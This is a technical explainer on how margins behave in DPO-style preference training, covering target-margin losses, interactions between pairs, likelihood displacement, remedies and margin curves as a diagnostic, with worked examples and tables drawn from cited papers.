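Several alternatives to DPO build a target margin into the loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) treats DPO and two of these alternatives, IPO and the hinge loss, as members of one family. Each loss applies a different convex function to the gap between the chosen and rejected scores, and the function's slope at a given gap determines how strong the update is.

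*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Azar, Rowland and colleagues, introduces identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO addresses the concern that DPO overfits the pairs and ignores the KL penalty when preferences are unanimous or nearly so. Under the ideal-margin formula, unanimous preferences make the ideal margin infinite, so the optimal model gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the penalty's strength $\beta$.

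IPO replaces the reward in the KL-penalised objective with the probability that the model's response beats one drawn from a fixed comparison policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) restates the optimum as the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{P/\tau}$, where $P$ is the response's chance of winning and $\tau$ takes the place of $\beta$. The multiplier is bounded because $P$ cannot exceed 1.

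Suppose the comparison policy produces only the two responses in the pair, equally often, and everyone prefers the chosen one. The chosen response then wins 75% of the time, counting a draw against itself as half a win, and the rejected one wins 25%. The difference is one half, and dividing by $\tau$ gives the target in IPO's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

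As before, $\delta$ is the log-probability margin, so the loss is the squared difference between how far training has moved the margin and the target $1/(2\tau)$. If the shift exceeds the target, the slope changes sign and further updates reduce the margin. When annotators disagree, the shift that minimises the average squared loss is $(\alpha - \tfrac12)/\tau$. The table compares the ideal shifts under the two losses.

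| Share preferring the chosen response | DPO's ideal reward margin | DPO's ideal shift in log-probability margin ($\beta = 0.1$) | IPO's ideal shift ($\tau = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 11 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | unbounded | unbounded | 5.0 |

The choice of $\beta$ and $\tau$ scales the target margins without changing how they vary with agreement. As agreement rises from 99% to 100%, IPO's target barely changes, while DPO's becomes infinite.

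*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the IPO loss controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, but not how far either one is from the reference model. If both log-probabilities fell by 50, the loss would not change. The same IPO settings can also behave differently across papers. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) writes the loss as $(\tau\Delta - \tfrac12)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the shift in the log-probability margin. This version has the same target as the original IPO loss but is $\tau^2$ times as large, so with plain gradient descent, the same $\tau$ and learning rate give much smaller steps when $\tau$ is well below 1.

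The hinge loss stops more abruptly. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi et al., 2023) uses $\max(0,\, d - \delta_\theta)$ for each pair, where $d$ is the required gap, set to 1 in the experiments. The weight is constant until the log-probability margin reaches $d$, then zero. Because the formula has no reference model, how far a pair's margin must rise depends on where it starts. A pair that starts at −20 must rise by 21, while one that starts at +1 gets no gradient from this term. A separate SFT term keeps the model near its starting point.

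Even when the loss sets a target for the gap, other properties of the model can keep changing. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on a fixed set of human comparisons between other models' summaries, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the model's outputs kept getting longer without stabilizing. Training on ranked samples from their own fine-tuned model converged. They suspected that the summaries in the fixed set were too different from what their model would write.

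SimPO's "target margin" $\gamma$ delays the slowdown in the gap's growth but doesn't stop the growth. The weight on a pair is $\sigma(\gamma - s)$, where $s$ is the gap between the two length-normalised scores. At $s = \gamma$ the weight is still 0.5, the same as DPO's at the start, and it never reaches zero. The push therefore continues past the target, although *The Alignment Paradox* describes it as persisting until the gap gets there. With $\gamma = 1$, the same fixed $k$ and a starting gap of zero, the gap reaches 4 after about 24 time units, compared with 58 for DPO. If annotators disagree, the ideal gap is $\gamma + \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, and with one-sided labels it is unbounded, as in DPO.

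The best $\gamma$ also depends on the data. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) reports that datasets with small gaps between chosen and rejected responses favour a smaller $\gamma$, and suggests this is because such responses share many tokens, which need little separation. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives each pair its own target margin. Its algorithm keeps a queue of recent margins and divides a fixed total among the pairs, with a penalty when the shares are far from equal.

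### How pairs move one another's margins

A training set contains thousands of pairs, and they all change the same parameters. Im and Li worked out what this does to the margins in a simplified setting where each response is a single token and training changes only the model's last layer. Let $g(x)$ be the vector with which the network represents prompt $x$ just before that layer. Up to a constant that sets the speed, the margin of pair $j$ then changes at the rate

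$$\frac{dm_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-m_i)\; s_{ij}\; g(x_i)^{\top} g(x_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of training pairs. The number $s_{ij}$ records how far two pairs share their preferences. It is 2 if they have the same chosen and the same rejected response, 0 if all four responses differ, and −2 if one pair's chosen response is the other's rejected one and vice versa. The last factor, a dot product, is large when the network represents the two prompts similarly and zero when their representations are perpendicular.

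Dropping every term except $i=j$ gives the one-pair growth curve. When the other terms are included, training on similar pairs can raise a pair's margin even if the model never trains on that pair. It can also lower the margin if similar prompts have the opposite label. A model can therefore approach a sensible finite margin even when each pair has only one vote. For example, if nine near-identical pairs are labelled one way and a tenth is labelled the other, they act much like one pair with 90% agreement, as long as the network represents them alike.

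Im and Li tested the theory with Anthropic's persona dataset, in which the model answers yes or no to whether it would say a statement, such as one expressing a preference for safe investments. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 2 on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas. For the same number of steps, training margins grew faster with fewer personas, as the theory predicts, and margins on new statements followed the same trend. Most of the network's representation was common to all personas. After Im and Li subtracted that common part, the representations of different personas were nearly perpendicular, as their proof assumes.

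Im and Li also prove an upper bound on the share of unseen pairs with a non-positive margin. The simplified bound drops below 100% only with several billion examples per group of similar prompts, so it is not a practical guarantee, though an appendix gives a tighter version. For responses of many tokens, the equation gains extra terms that depend on the probabilities the model gives each token, and Im and Li offer no guarantee for this case. But every term still contains the dot products between representations, so similar contexts probably still influence one another.

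### A thousand passes over a hundred pairs

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, followed the weights $\sigma(-m)$ through much longer training. To measure each pair's total contribution, they summed its weight over all steps. If all pairs contributed equally, the top 10% would hold 10% of the sum. In GPT-2 Medium, trained on 1,000 pairs of Anthropic's dialogue data, the share held by the top 10% rose from 11% after one pass to 44% after 1,000 passes. In Llama 3 8B, trained on 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs, it reached 52% after only three passes.

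Their explanation treats the margins as linear functions of the parameter change and assumes that some change would make them all positive. Then the direction of the change converges to the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a change of a given size. Only the pairs at that smallest margin determine the direction. Sasaki and Sato estimate that, in the setting with 100 pairs, at most 14 pairs do so for GPT-2 Small and at most 11 for GPT-2 Medium. As the direction converges, the size of the change keeps growing, and the margins grow with it.

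It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary training, because many DPO runs make only one pass over a large dataset. After one pass, the top tenth's share was still between 11% and 12% in all four models. In such a run, the model trains on each pair once, and the pair's weight depends mainly on the margin it has already gained from training on similar pairs.

Sasaki and Sato also recorded average log-probabilities for GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, on 100 pairs:

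| Pass | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Log-probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap grew elevenfold even though the chosen responses became less likely, because the rejected ones fell almost three times as far. Both can fall because the loss depends only on the difference between them. Growth slowed, as the theory requires, from about 0.43 per pass over the first hundred passes to 0.08 per pass afterwards, but it had not stopped after a thousand passes over the same hundred pairs.

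We can use these numbers to roughly check the growth curve. If $\beta$ was the usual 0.1, the rise since the first pass corresponds to a reward margin of about 4.2 at pass 100 and nearly 12 at pass 1,000. But a constant $k$ that fits the margin at pass 100 predicts only 6.5 at pass 1,000. The formula can match both points only if $\beta$ was close to 0.03. If $\beta$ was 0.1, the margin grew well beyond what the fixed-gradient assumption allows.

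### Training pairs and held-out pairs

Im and Li's equation also holds for a pair outside the training set. A training pair's own term in the sum always raises its margin, since $s_{jj} = 2$ and the dot product of a vector with itself is positive. A held-out pair has no such term, so its margin moves only through what it shares with the training pairs.

This weighting could explain overfitting. Early in training all pairs have similar weights, and the updates mostly reflect what many pairs have in common, so training and held-out margins rise together. Later the easy pairs have almost no weight, so the updates come mainly from the hard ones. Some of these are hard because they are unusual or wrongly labelled. Fitting the hard pairs raises their margins but does little to raise held-out margins, and may even lower them. A held-out pair's margin also has no effect on how fast it changes. If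 it is still negative when the training weights have shrunk to nearly nothing, it will tend to stay negative.

The average held-out margin can hide overfitting. Suppose that 70% of held-out pairs have a margin of $+m$ and 30% have a margin of $-m$. As $m$ grows from 0.85 to 4, the average margin rises from 0.34 to 1.6 and the accuracy stays at 70%, but the average loss doubles, from 0.61 to 1.22. The loss rises because it penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the model has also become more confident about its mistakes. A rising held-out loss can therefore reveal overfitting while the held-out margin is still going up.

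Margins on training and held-out pairs can be close even when both are large. In Yuan's runs on company filings, the two average margins ended at about 7, within 0.2 of each other. Those held-out pairs were the same kind as the training pairs, as were the new persona statements in Im and Li's test. The equation gives no reason to expect a similar result on prompts that the network represents differently from anything in the training set.

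### Where in a response the margin arises

The reward margin is a sum of contributions from individual tokens, but DPO computes one weight from the total and applies it to every token. Suppose a pair has a margin of 6 that comes entirely from the last few tokens. Every token then gets a weight of about 0.002, including earlier tokens where the model has learned nothing.

*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) changes this by cutting both responses into segments and giving each pair of matching segments its own log-sigmoid term. In the example, segments that had contributed nothing would keep their starting weight of 0.5. Oi and colleagues used the method to train Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems and measured where the margin lay along the response at three stages.

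Early in training, most of the margin was in the middle and later parts of the solution, where correct and incorrect solutions differ most. By the middle stage, it had shifted towards the beginning, where a solution sets up the problem. Late in training, it was sharply concentrated at the end, near the final answer. Oi and colleagues interpret this as the model first repairing unstable late steps, then the set-up, and finally the tokens that state the answer.

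That reading goes somewhat beyond the measurements, which cover one model and one kind of task. The method may also partly explain the order, because when segments are weighted separately, one that has gained a large margin drops out of training while the others continue. Standard DPO has no such mechanism, so its margins may be distributed differently. In mathematics, a late margin concentrated near the final answer could mean that the model reasons better, or that it has mainly learned which answers to these problems are correct.

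## How the margin can grow while the chosen response becomes less likely

In Sasaki and Sato's thousand-pass run, the margin kept growing while the chosen responses became less likely. This is possible because the loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Shorter DPO runs often show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

### Three ways to reach the same margin

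The margin grows if the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. It also grows if both fall and the rejected one falls further, or if both rise and the chosen one rises further. With $\beta = 0.1$, these three outcomes look identical on a margin plot:

| What happens | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Reward margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
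| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +8 | −12 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| Both fall | −10 | −30 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| Both rise | +30 | +10 | 2.0 | 0.127 |

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to summarise Reddit posts, using a range of preference losses (*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*). Under DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both tended to fall, while in some other runs both rose. The researchers measured this on an evaluation set, so the pattern isn't confined to pairs the model has trained on.

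How much this matters depends on what the pairs are for. If the rejected response is dangerous, a training run that makes it more likely has failed, whatever the margin. If the chosen response is a correct proof or the work of a much stronger model, developers want it to become more likely, or at least not less likely. But when both responses are samples from a half-trained model, Yuan and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether either should become more or less likely.

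### What one training step does

Write $a$ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and $b$ for the gradient of the rejected one's. One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss moves the parameters by $C(a-b)$, where $C = \eta\beta\sigma(-m)$ is the learning rate $\eta$ times the pair's weight. For a small step, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this movement:

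$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|a\|^2 - a\cdot b\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(a\cdot b - \|b\|^2\big).$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $C\|a-b\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin rises with every small step on that pair. But the chosen response becomes more likely only if $a\cdot b$ is less than $\|a\|^2$, and the rejected one becomes less likely only if $a\cdot b$ is less than $\|b\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues call this *gradient entanglement*, because the change in each response's likelihood depends on the other's gradient through the dot product.

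Suppose the squared lengths are 4 and 9, and set $C = 1$ for simplicity:

| $\|a\|^2$ | $\|b\|^2$ | $a\cdot b$ | Chosen | Rejected | Log-probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

With a dot product of 5, both responses become less likely, but the margin still rises by 3. With a dot product of 3, the chosen response becomes more likely. Swapping the two lengths and keeping the dot product at 5, as in the last row, makes both responses more likely. A single step can't make the chosen response less likely and the rejected one more likely, because the dot product would have to exceed both squared lengths. It can't exceed $\|a\|\|b\|$, which is 6 here and always lies between the two squared lengths.

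Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response's gradient usually has a larger norm than the chosen response's, so the two probabilities fall together more often than they rise together. One likely reason is that SFT has often already made the chosen text probable, and near-certain tokens have small gradients.

### Why the gradients overlap

Chosen and rejected responses tend to share a lot of text. Yuan and colleagues analysed two responses that are identical except for one token in the middle. Before that token, the contexts are the same, so the upward and downward pushes cancel. At that token, the chosen version becomes more likely. After it, the same words follow slightly different contexts, and DPO raises their probability in the chosen context while lowering it in the rejected one. If the network processes the two contexts almost alike, the downward push carries over to the chosen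 response. The proof assumes that the shared words were already more likely after the chosen token than after the rejected one. Each of them then becomes less likely overall in the chosen response, and a longer shared ending lowers that response's probability more.

In a test of this, GPT-2 Small was trained to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more likely. It became less likely when both ended with the word "sentiment", and its probability fell further when both ended with "sentiment based on my judgement".

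However, in the runs with shared endings, the measured gradients satisfied the condition for the chosen response's log-probability to rise, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation was too loose. The formula explains how both log-probabilities can fall, but it doesn't reliably predict what will happen to a particular pair, especially since training on other pairs changes the same log-probabilities.

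### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so other responses gain whatever the chosen and rejected ones lose. The DPO loss does not depend on whether those other responses are good or bad. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one prompt and three possible responses. One label prefers the first response to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and no label mentions the third. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. The trained model can meet this condition with probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) or, in the limit, (0, 0, 1), where it always gives the response that nobody evaluated.

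The tie is exact when labels contradict each other, but consistent labels also allow models with very different probabilities to have the same loss. A model with probabilities of 0.50 for the chosen response, 0.05 for the rejected one and 0.45 for everything else has the same loss as a model with 0.010, 0.001 and 0.989, because the chosen response is ten times as likely as the rejected one in both. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences, after SFT on the preferred one. With DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, both sequences became less likely, and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

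Which responses gain depends on how the network produces probabilities. A language model applies the softmax function to its logits, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to 1. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one token also raises the logit of every other token, in proportion to the probability that token already has. Here is the effect of one such step (of size 2) on a choice between four tokens:

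| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 70% | 87% |
| Second most likely token | 20% | 9% |
| Chosen token | 9% | 3% |
| Rejected token | 1% | 0.04% |

The rejected token started with a probability of only 1%, so most of the 17 percentage points gained by the most likely token came from the other two tokens. The ratio of the chosen token's probability to the rejected token's rose from 9 to 78. Ren and Sutherland described this *squeezing effect* in 2025 and showed that it appears even in multiclass logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network. It is strongest when the rejected response is already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, attributes the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model is already unlikely to produce but that still generate large, noisy gradients.

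The table shows only the downward push on the rejected token, but a DPO step also pushes the chosen token up. When the two tokens compete for the same position, the side effects of the two pushes cancel, and the chosen token becomes more likely. But two long responses soon diverge. Most rejected tokens then appear in contexts where no chosen token is pushed up to offset the squeeze, and the network's shared weights can carry the effect into similar contexts.

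In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) reproduced the logistic-regression experiment and then measured squeezing in Pythia-410M, a small language model, on Anthropic's dialogue data. The log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.9 and that of rejected responses by 26.4, so the margin between them grew by about 14.5. The log-probability of the model's own most likely outputs rose by 5.9, while that of unrelated responses fell by 27.6, more than that of rejected responses.

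*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the lost probability as dispersing randomly among responses outside the dataset. In its toy model, which picks one of ten responses to each of four prompts, the chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it to two responses that appeared in no pair. With only two such responses, the experiment can't distinguish dispersal from squeezing. The Pythia measurements fit squeezing better, because unrelated responses generally lost probability. In the toy model, the effect was mildest when both responses in a pair started out fairly likely, as they would in on-policy data.

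Part of the explanation in *3D-Properties* is less convincing. Yan and colleagues conclude that suppression of the rejected response takes over the training because the derivative of the loss with respect to that response's probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. But a network changes probabilities through logits, so the derivative with respect to the log-probability is more relevant. That derivative has size $\beta\sigma(-m)$, the same as for the chosen response, and it shrinks as the margin grows.

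### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training even though the loss also falls. The paper calls this benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

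To test whether long responses or conflicting pairs were the cause, they removed both. They used Anthropic's persona statements, which a model answers with a single word. After one pass of SFT on the chosen answers, they ran DPO on one prompt per run. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Notable words that gained |
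|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the chosen and rejected words had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the chosen word mostly went to other spellings of it, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it say "Yes". Similar results appeared without the SFT step and with IPO in place of DPO.

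These falls are consistent with Yuan and colleagues' proof that a single chosen token must become more likely, because the proof lets training change only the last layer and assumes that the model spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens. Razin and colleagues also let training change the hidden vector, which represents the prompt. The model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the hidden vector and that token's own vector. DPO pushes the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points that way.

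A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how probability can move from the chosen response, "No", to an unrelated one, "Yes". Suppose the token vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for the rejected response, "Never", and (2, 1) for "Yes". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (1, 1). Moving the hidden vector by that amount changes the logit of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. If the model started with 85% on "No", 10% on "Yes" and 5% on "Never", it ends with 13%, 86% and 0.1%. The log-probability margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2, which lowers the loss. This happens because the vectors for "No" and "Never" both have large negative first coordinates, which mostly cancel in the subtraction and leave a direction close to that of "Yes".

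For longer responses, the same analysis leads to a similarity score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition above, with hidden vectors in place of gradients, and it needs only a forward pass through the model. A higher score means training on the pair is more likely to lower the probability of the chosen response. On the preference datasets UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while measures based on shared tokens or other comparisons of hidden vectors did not.

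Razin and colleagues then used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, with refusals as the preferred responses. On SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. The CHES score suggests an explanation. If the rejected response is also a refusal, worded slightly differently, then making it less likely also makes the chosen refusal less likely, and compliant answers are among the responses that can become more likely instead.

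Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding an SFT retention term. This makes similarity within pairs a credible cause of the drop rather than just a correlate. A developer watching only the margin would have had no warning, since displacement by definition happens while the training loss is falling.

### When a falling chosen likelihood is harmless

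Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues present a reason to expect the chosen reward to fall in a healthy run. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. Averaging over them is then roughly the same as averaging over the reference model's own outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

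The average on the left therefore starts at zero and has to fall as the model moves away from the reference, even if every change is an improvement. Suppose the chosen responses to a prompt are an even mix of a good answer and a mediocre one, and SFT has taught the model to give each half the time. If DPO then raises the good answer to 80% and lowers the mediocre one to 20%, the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls by 0.22.

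"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the chosen reward on held-out pairs fell, GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries more often at first, but less often past a certain point. The paper concludes that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even necessary for improvement under the standard procedure.

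The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The KL argument explains why the average should fall when the chosen responses match the reference model's outputs. It applies less clearly to pairs written by other models or people, which a short SFT stage may not have taught the model to imitate. It also doesn't establish how much decline is safe. The same fall could come from better answers or from compliance with unsafe requests, and in the refusal experiment the lost probability clearly went to compliance.

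Chosen likelihood falls in some DPO runs but not in others. Mouiche and Bahi found a drop of 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B on Anthropic's dialogues but only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B on the same data. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses became more likely.

### How the remedies change each part

Most remedies leave the gradients as they are and change how strongly each one counts. If a step moves the parameters in the direction $d_w a - d_l b$ and the gradients overlap ($a \cdot b > 0$), the chosen response holds steady or rises, and the rejected one holds steady or falls, as long as

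$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{\|b\|^2}{a\cdot b}.$$

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, call this range the *disentanglement band*. In the example with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and a dot product of 5, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio is always 1, so both responses become less likely here. A ratio above 1.8 would make both more likely.

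*DPO-Positive* subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model. While the penalty applies, the loss weights the chosen response's log-probability $1+\lambda$ times as heavily as the rejected response's, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Once the chosen response is back at its starting probability, the loss reduces to ordinary DPO, so the penalty does not push that probability any higher.

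An *SFT retention term* pushes up the probability of the chosen response throughout training, while DPO's push fades as the margin grows. With a weight of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of the upward push on the chosen response to the downward push on the rejected one therefore rises from 21 at the start of training to over 550 when the margin reaches 4. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. The retention term drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 1 and took the model far from the reference, while DPO-Positive kept it close. With a much smaller weight, their loss behaved almost the same as DPO's.

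*Bounded-DPO* limits how much suppressing the rejected response can reduce the loss. It replaces that response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. With an equal mixture and $\beta = 0.1$, even complete suppression adds only 0.07 to the margin in the loss, so nearly all further growth must come from the chosen response. For a single pair whose loss falls at every step, the chosen response provably keeps at least half its original probability.

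Cho and colleagues compared all of these on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with SFT retention term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

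The test was independent for DPO-Positive and the retention term, and neither beat DPO on all three measures. Bounded-DPO did, but its own designers ran the test. They ran each configuration once, and each IFEval score, based on 541 prompts, has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of these gaps could be chance.

Another approach is to train only whichever part of the margin is lagging. *BPO* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the margin with the smaller of the chosen reward and the negative of the rejected reward (scaled by a constant). The loss can then keep falling only if both parts improve. On five sets of competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 46.7% with BPO, 44.9% with DPO-Positive and 41.0% with DPO. SFT alone reached 44.4%, which suggests that DPO damaged the model's mathematics and that the remedies mostly repaired the damage. About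 4.7 points of BPO's 5.7-point gain over DPO come from one exam, AIME 2024, where the model solved nine of the 30 problems instead of two.

Two methods from 2026 adjust the gradients as training proceeds. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected part of the margin by a "gate" that shrinks when the rejected response is already improbable, which is where squeezing is worst. On Pythia-410M, their table shows how differently the same training pairs can move the model:

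| Method | Log-probability margin | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after extended SFT | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO (gate based on average token probability) | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO and gated DPO reached the same margin, but of the two, only gated DPO made the chosen responses more likely. Cal-DPO, an older method that trains implicit rewards towards fixed targets, raised their likelihood almost as much without a gate. The gate also raised chosen likelihood in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The evidence that this improves answers is weak. Judges preferred the gated models 52% to 69% of the time, but on only 30 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 9 points.

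Chen, Wu and colleagues instead estimate the lengths of the two gradients during training and set the ratio $d_w/d_l$ to $\|b\|/\|a\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the worked example, this ratio is 1.5, so the chosen response rises by 1 and the rejected one falls by 1.5, whereas DPO lowered the chosen response by 1 and the rejected one by 4. Yuan and colleagues had proposed the same ratio in 2024.

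On Mistral-7B, this *reward calibration* raised DPO's average score over six benchmarks by 12.2 points and raised the score of another loss, DDRO, by 19.8. But both uncalibrated runs had plainly gone wrong, each scoring 23% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which the other methods reached about 60%. For the five losses that had trained normally on Mistral, calibration changed the average by between −0.05 and +0.39 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO gained 0.48. Open-ended answers from the smaller Pythia-2.8B improved more clearly, with the calibrated DPO model winning about 70% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. Keeping the chosen response likely can therefore save a collapsing run, but it made little difference to the benchmark averages of runs that were training normally.

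## Why the margin is used as a training diagnostic

Almost every DPO tool plots the margin, even though it can rise while the chosen responses become less likely. The first reason is that it takes almost no extra computation. In the DPO code that Lambert reproduces, two extra lines compute the chosen and rejected rewards from the log-probabilities already needed for the loss, and subtracting the rejected reward from the chosen one gives the margin at every training step.

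Testing the model's own answers takes far more work than measuring the margin, because the model has to write them one token at a time and something has to grade them. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), assessing one checkpoint required running a complete agent on four benchmarks, and the budget covered only four checkpoints for each of the paper's own variants and one for each baseline. Scoring an existing response takes a single pass through the model, so even margins on held-out data are quick to compute.

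The margin is also more closely connected to training than most easily computed statistics. The DPO loss on a pair depends only on its margin, so if no margin changes, the loss has not improved. A flat curve is therefore strong evidence that training has failed, though a rising curve is much weaker evidence that it has succeeded. The margin is also easy to interpret, since $\sigma(m)$ is the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the chosen response wins. A margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. The margin also keeps changing after accuracy has reached 100% and the loss has levelled off near zero.

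### What a margin curve can reveal

The first reading checks the set-up. If training starts from the reference model, every margin should be zero and the loss should be 0.693. Margins scattered on both sides of zero mean that the starting model differs from the reference, perhaps because someone loaded the wrong checkpoint or stored the two models at different precisions. The average margin may still be close to zero, but the loss will be above 0.693, because negative margins raise it more than positive ones lower it.

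Swapped labels are hard to spot from the margin. If a script reverses the chosen and rejected columns throughout the dataset, the margin still rises as the model learns to prefer the worse responses, because the software computes it from the same reversed labels. A few dozen hand-checked pairs would expose the mistake, since their margins would fall below zero.

The ordinary log is more useful when only some labels are wrong. If a tenth of the pairs in a set of similar pairs have swapped labels, the model learns mainly from the other nine tenths. On new pairs of this kind, the margin might then reach +2 where the label is right and −2 where it is wrong, giving a mean of 1.6 and an accuracy that stays at 90%. A histogram would show a separate cluster of negative margins, but someone would still have to read those pairs, because a difficult pair can have a negative margin even when its label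 is correct.

The curve also helps developers choose a learning rate, which they can't just copy from another project. *Zephyr* (2023), the report on an early open chat model trained with DPO, gives a peak rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, one-fortieth of the rate in its SFT stage. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to that company's training service, suggests $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$, and Yuan used $5\times10^{-5}$ for a small adapter. If the rate is too low, the margin might still be 0.05 after several hundred steps, with the loss at 0.668. If it is too high, the margin rises sharply almost at once and swings between batches. A small $\beta$ can also keep the margin low, so it is worth dividing the margin by $\beta$ before concluding that the learning rate is too low.

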